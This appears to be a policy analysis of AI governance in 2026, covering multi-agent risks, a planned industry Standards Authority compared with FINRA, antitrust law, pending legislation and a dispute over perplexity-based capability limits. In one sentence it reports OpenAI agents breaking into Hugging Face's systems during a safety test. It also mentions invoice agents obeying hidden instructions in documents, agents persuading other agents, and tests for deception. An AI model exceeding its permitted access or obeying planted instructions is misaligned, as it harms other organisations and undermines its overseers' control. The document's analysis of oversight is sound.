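When two companies' agents deal with each other, even a perfect division of duties inside each supply chain may not be enough. Australia's government paid the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study this. In August 2026, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sorted such cases by how much governance the agents have in common:

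| Level | An invoice example | Who can set and enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The manufacturer's invoice-reading agent passes work to its payment agent | The manufacturer |
| Several organisations under shared rules | The manufacturer's and suppliers' agents trade on one marketplace | The members together, through the marketplace |
| Open environment | The manufacturer's agent answers an unknown agent on the internet | No central authority |

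At the first level, the manufacturer can change or stop either agent. At the second, it can stop only its own agent, and the members may want different things. A supplier gains if its agent persuades the manufacturer's agent to pay early, so it has little reason to fix an agent that is too persuasive. Somebody has to write and enforce the shared rules. This could be a marketplace, a regulator or an industry body such as the one three AI companies were planning by late 2026. At the third level, safety depends on public infrastructure such as agent identities.

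The study identifies who can act on each risk it examines and describes the gap where nobody can. This is more precise than most of what larger consultations have produced. The researchers consulted ten people about industry practice and received detailed comments on drafts from five, one of whom was in both groups. They could be precise partly because nobody had to accept the result. The study makes no policy recommendations, and the Australian government has not committed to anything in it.

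It also points to a limit of consultation. An open environment, unlike a marketplace, has no list of members to invite to a meeting. Some agents there may belong to people who have never heard of the standard, or who would break it on purpose.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies how AI systems interact, addressed the same problem in a memo based on a workshop it held in Paris with the Brookings Institution. The foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* summarised the memo in September. Four of the memo's five proposals overlap with the Singapore and Australian work: standard identities for agents, tests of how agents behave together, constant monitoring with automatic containment, and early reporting of incidents.

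The fifth proposal is to use liability, insurance and public purchasing to reward companies for good conduct. This could work even where the parties cannot all meet. If an insurer charged more to cover agents without a traceable identity, or a government refused to buy such agents, integrators would have a reason to add traceable identities before a committee had finished the standard.

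## July to December 2026: AI companies plan a standards body of their own

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety test. People who wanted outsiders to test agents before release had relied mostly on evidence from laboratory experiments, but they could now cite a real intrusion at another company.

### From a federal watchdog to a private one

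Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would hand over their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

The body would decide which benchmark scores make a model "frontier-class" and update its tests perhaps every quarter. Models below the threshold, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The rules would cover any model above it, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. Tests of agents could check for attempts to bypass safety guardrails and signs of deception. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*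 (2026) noted that under the plan the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

Hassabis's main rivals, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, also favoured outside testing before release and an American-led body that could limit access to dangerous models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). White House officials had their own reasons to consider the idea, as worries about cyberattacks had already pushed them into improvised regulation twice that summer. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, wrote that support for the idea was building but questioned whether it was a good one.

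The federal plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Zuckerberg had reportedly also advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men had commercial reasons to object. Meta competes with the three companies behind the proposed industry body, and Nvidia sells chips to developers that might buy fewer during a slowdown.

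The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already in talks, to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that their discussions began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

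On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, and their tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four planned tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release,
- writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents,
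- spelling out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group was still debating whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, the government's testing centre, might lack the resources to do all the testing frontier models need. The group had discussed former officials such as Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar for the top posts, and Beth Barnes of METR and the researcher Paul Christiano for scientific adviser. It had not yet approached all the candidates.

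In October, the White House and several leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the commitment a voluntary path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. By early December the companies had not announced the launch of the Standards Authority.

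### How FINRA works

Hassabis and the three companies all took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and over 600,000 people who work for them. Congress authorized bodies of this kind in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm that it expels usually has to close its brokerage business.

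Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit organisation funded mainly by member fees. The fees vary with a firm's revenue, staff and trading, so large firms pay much more than small ones. No firm can stop paying without leaving the industry.

FINRA's board includes industry and public governors, and the public governors must outnumber the others. FINRA reserves some industry seats for small and medium-sized firms, which prevents the largest banks from taking them all.

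*Rule-making* starts with FINRA's staff and committees. Suppose they want brokers to keep records of advice given by an AI agent. FINRA's board approves a draft rule, often after asking members for comments, and sends it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. The SEC publishes the draft for public comment and approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change a FINRA rule on its own initiative.

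FINRA *examines* each firm at least once every four years and the riskiest ones every year, and it investigates complaints in between. Firms and their employees have to hand over documents and answer questions, and FINRA can punish a refusal even if it finds nothing else wrong.

*Penalties* range from fines to a lifetime ban. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. A firm that disagrees with a decision can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

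The SEC therefore supervises both FINRA's rules and its punishments, and it inspects FINRA itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private organisation may not use that kind of power without government control.

FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage business while he ran an enormous fraud through the investment advice side of the same firm. FINRA said afterwards that it had no authority over investment advisers. A body that examines only AI models might likewise approve a model without checking what an integrator had connected it to.

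### The two bodies compared

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all firms that trade for the public | Developers of any model above a threshold | Three founders, with membership rules undecided |
| Funding | Compulsory member fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Leading candidates under discussion |
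| Rules | Take effect under SEC control | Body develops tests, with federal oversight | Companies' own body decides |
| Examination | Every one to four years, and after complaints | Up to 30 days before a model's release | Support for outside tests, with its own role undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no access to the American market | Not announced |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |

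Like FINRA, the Standards Authority would deal with matters such as rules, incidents and auditors, but it would lack most of what makes firms obey FINRA. It would be closer to the payment card council, which also has no public supervisor. But the card networks could refuse to serve a shop that broke the rules, while Google cannot stop OpenAI from selling a model. OpenAI could also leave the authority if it disliked a decision, as the advertisers left the Do Not Track group. Outside pressure might make leaving harder, for example if insurers or government buyers began to ask for the authority's approval.

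The three companies planning the body all develop models and sell agents, and Google is also a cloud provider. Independent system integrators, other cloud providers and deployers such as the manufacturer have no announced role. Nor do the clerk who uses the invoice agent and the supplier it fails to pay. Hassabis proposed putting open-source representatives on the board but did not mention integrators or deployers.

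Their absence would affect the rules. A reporting system written by and for developers could miss most failures of ordinary agents, because the manufacturer is the first to see a wrong payment. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports a separate project, Appia, that could cover more of the chain. Appia is meant to turn existing standards into assessment criteria for cases where different organisations develop the model, the infrastructure and the application. Its specifications might suit the invoice agent better than the authority's.

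### The companies' case

Hassabis argued for industry funding on the grounds that the body would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. AI companies have most of both. He also expected the companies to help develop the first tests, until the body could write its own secret tests that developers could not train for.

Speed is another advantage. The European committee took about three years to publish its first requested standard, whereas Hassabis wanted new tests every few months. A standard that limits a model's ability to find software flaws could be useless after one new release, so a slower body's tests might always be out of date.

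Common rules could also remove the penalty for caution. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to delay a new model for a month of safety tests. If both delay, each loses 5 in late sales. If only one delays, it loses 30 because customers go to its rival, which gains 25. Each developer that tests also saves both of them 20, since a serious accident would damage the whole industry. Compared with no testing, one developer's payoffs are:

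| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 35 | −10 |
| Developer skips the tests | 45 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, each developer earns 10 more by skipping the tests, so neither tests and both get nothing. If a common rule made them both test, each would get 35. The two invoice firms had no reason to abandon a file format once they had agreed on it, but each developer would gain by breaking the agreement, so the rule needs a penalty of more than 10.

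The agreement also needs wide membership. If a developer outside it kept releasing models and took so many customers that each member lost 45 instead of 5 from a month's delay, the members would do better with no rule. Meta's position therefore matters more than one missing member might suggest.

Caution can put a company at a disadvantage in practice. OpenAI said in November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". This example supports common rules with penalties for breaking them, but the companies have not announced any penalties.

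### The critics and five design questions

The plan for self-regulation drew objections as soon as it became known. Stan names Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics. Twenty-one countries and the EU had called for international oversight two days before The Information's report, and PYMNTS's *AI Companies and World Leaders Race to Write Safety Rules* (2026) treats the two efforts as competing. The lack of a public supervisor is a serious weakness of the plan, but it does not show that the three companies wanted to avoid one, since they had first asked for federal oversight.

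Under the reported plan, Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would not face assessment in the first round but could come under the standards once their models reached a threshold that the authority sets. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that these developers would then have to meet rules they had no part in writing. For instance, a company that publishes its weights could not comply with a rule to monitor every user, although this would be routine for a company that runs its own model. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, because nobody can recall published weights, but the companies that would gain customers from it should not decide alone whether to adopt it.

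*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, gives the most detailed advice on design. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They think a body like FINRA could work, but that its success will depend on the answers to five questions.

Evaluators find it hard to stay independent of the companies that fund them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own products, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. The public majority on FINRA's board helps, but public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest that cause the board's priorities to drift.

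The standards body would face *national security* problems that FINRA never had. A test might reveal how to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. The body could become an extension of the intelligence agencies if officials classified too much, but if it avoided dangerous subjects, an adversary might discover a model's abilities first.

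*Legitimacy* matters because other governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies, and the public may not trust one that tests for cyberattacks but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

The companies control access to their models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. They currently let evaluators see models one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements.

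*Measurement* is immature. Models reach the top of a benchmark soon after it appears, published results often omit their uncertainty, and the next model update can make a certificate out of date. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single score.

They answer the first question by proposing to separate three functions that companies might otherwise control together. Only non-industry money would fund the specifications, which define what counts as safe and tested. Companies would pay for shared infrastructure through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations, for example RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

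For an agent that pays invoices, a specification might limit how often the agent obeys instructions hidden in a document. The infrastructure would be a simulated inbox, accounting package and bank. The evaluator would send the agent several thousand invoices and count the payments it should not have made. OpenAI could pay for the simulated bank without gaining any control over the pass mark or the count.

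This is a better protection than a public majority on the board, because a single body with such a board would still depend on company money for every function. But the hardest funding problem remains, as Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the neutral money year after year. They also want companies to make multi-year financial commitments in the same agreements that guarantee access to models. Another option is a compulsory fee, which listed companies in the United States have had to pay since 2002 to support the country's accounting standards board. The board previously relied on voluntary contributions. The money still comes from industry, but a company cannot withhold it after a decision it dislikes. A compulsory fee needs a law, however, and the Standards Authority is going ahead without one.

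### When competitors agree to be careful

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal whatever the reason for them. Courts judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to delay new models could create legal problems because, like a cartel, it deprives customers of a product.

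Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because, under the Sherman Act, competitors cannot decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

Companies have also violated antitrust law through standards bodies. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the American electrical code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the leading maker of steel conduit. An AI safety rule that excluded open models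 could lead to a similar case.

The legal risk therefore rises with how much the companies agree on. Telling one another about a new attack is fairly safe, as is writing a common test that other developers can comment on. A promise not to release a model that fails the test is riskier, and a joint decision to slow down is the riskiest. Some of the people Mohanty interviewed had already blamed fear of antitrust investigations for the lack of coordination on agents.

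Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. For instance, they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A 2004 law also gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of their work, and a body that notifies the government in advance pays only actual damages if it loses a case, rather than triple damages. But the law protects only the body, not the companies taking part, and only if the body's procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A body run by three developers could fail to meet these conditions, so the developers have a legal reason to consult more widely.

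Public supervision offers stronger protection from antitrust liability. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because the SEC had the authority to review them. Without a supervisor, the Standards Authority lacks this possible protection and a check on its members. Hassabis wanted a federally overseen body to coordinate a slowdown. A private body would find such coordination much harder to defend.

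Congress could create an exemption. In July, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill to create a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). The bill may not cover an agreement to delay a model. Mills also cites critics who suspect that the leading companies' calls for safety rules are partly meant to hold back smaller rivals. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but it accepts that companies should hold safety talks and proposes a structure for them.

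A narrow exemption seems easier to justify than a broad one. Companies can warn each other about hidden instructions in invoices without discussing prices or release dates, and other developers lose nothing if they receive the same warnings. An exemption for slowing down would let competitors decide how long customers must wait, so it would need a public authority that could end the agreement.

### Public alternatives

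Governments were also working on AI safety. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the main state laws and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international declaration.

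| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed by Senator Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for developers |
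| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Paris Call | Signed on 9 November by six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents |

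The federal proposals would supply the supervisor that the Standards Authority lacks. If the two were combined, the private body could write tests while the regulator approved them and blocked models that failed, which is roughly how FINRA and the SEC divide the work. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule applies well to the break-in at Hugging Face but less well to the invoice agent, because the manufacturer that loses the money is a customer rather than a third party, and its integrator may have caused the mistake.

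New York's law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of its kind in any state. By 2028 someone will have to decide which auditors are competent, which the Standards Authority plans to do. If Illinois relied on the Authority's certificates, the companies would be helping to choose who may audit them. The state laws, like the European code, place duties on model developers but not on integrators.

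The Paris Call had wider international support but weaker terms. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it has no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. One of the three companies planning the Standards Authority thus declined to join the other two in an agreement much weaker than Hassabis's July proposal.

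The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would give public authorities more power. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls for a federal regulator to set standards after hearing from industry, government analysts and independent researchers. The standards could never fall below a level already set. That would rule out changes like those OpenAI and Anthropic made to their own safety frameworks, but it could also keep a requirement that turned out to be useless.

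The second idea uses the SEC's existing supervision of stock exchanges, which write their own rules as FINRA does. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that one exchange has asked the SEC to approve standards on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with yearly independent examinations and public reporting. The public can comment on the proposal, and the SEC makes the final decision. But an exchange has no power over companies that list elsewhere, and this one is very small.

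### The dispute over perplexity

Any of these bodies would need a way to measure when a model has become too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one on 22 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman took up the wider idea of limits. They want companies to agree on a series of limits, each of which a company could pass only after putting adequate safeguards in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

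Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model processes text in fragments and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. Suppose it assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four fragments that actually came next. The geometric mean of these is about 0.35, and the perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 2.8. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely fragments each time.

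Companies usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross a first limit until their methods of monitoring AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

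The measure is attractive for a standard because it falls fairly smoothly as models improve, so a company can tell before it finishes training that a model is approaching a limit. It also cannot reach a ceiling as quickly as an exam-style benchmark, on which several models may soon score nearly full marks.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's test losses but pointed out that nobody can compare them with OpenAI's, because each company tests on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so the same model would have a lower loss on it.

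The way a model divides words can change its perplexity, even on the same text. Suppose one model treats "invoice" as a single fragment and gives it a probability of 0.25, for a perplexity of 4. Another splits it into "in" and "voice" and gives each a probability of 0.5. Both models give the whole word a one-in-four chance, but the second has a perplexity of 2. A standard could correct for this by measuring the loss per character. Agreeing on a shared text that no company had used in training would be harder.

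Kaplan's larger objection is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In later stages, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated them the same. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

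This objection is particularly strong for agents, because much of their ability to break into another company's systems comes from later training, tools and the time they have to work, none of which affects the score. Pachocki's measure might still be useful as one of several, since a company that stayed within a perplexity limit would at least start from a weaker model.

A limit also gives companies a reason to make their models appear less capable, whereas testers normally have to check that companies did not raise their benchmark scores by training on the questions. A company could leave code that resembles the test out of its training data, score worse, and still have a model that is excellent at everything else. Neither of OpenAI's essays proposes an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Those evaluators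 would need to see the training data as well as the score, which is more access than any of the three companies has publicly promised to the Standards Authority.
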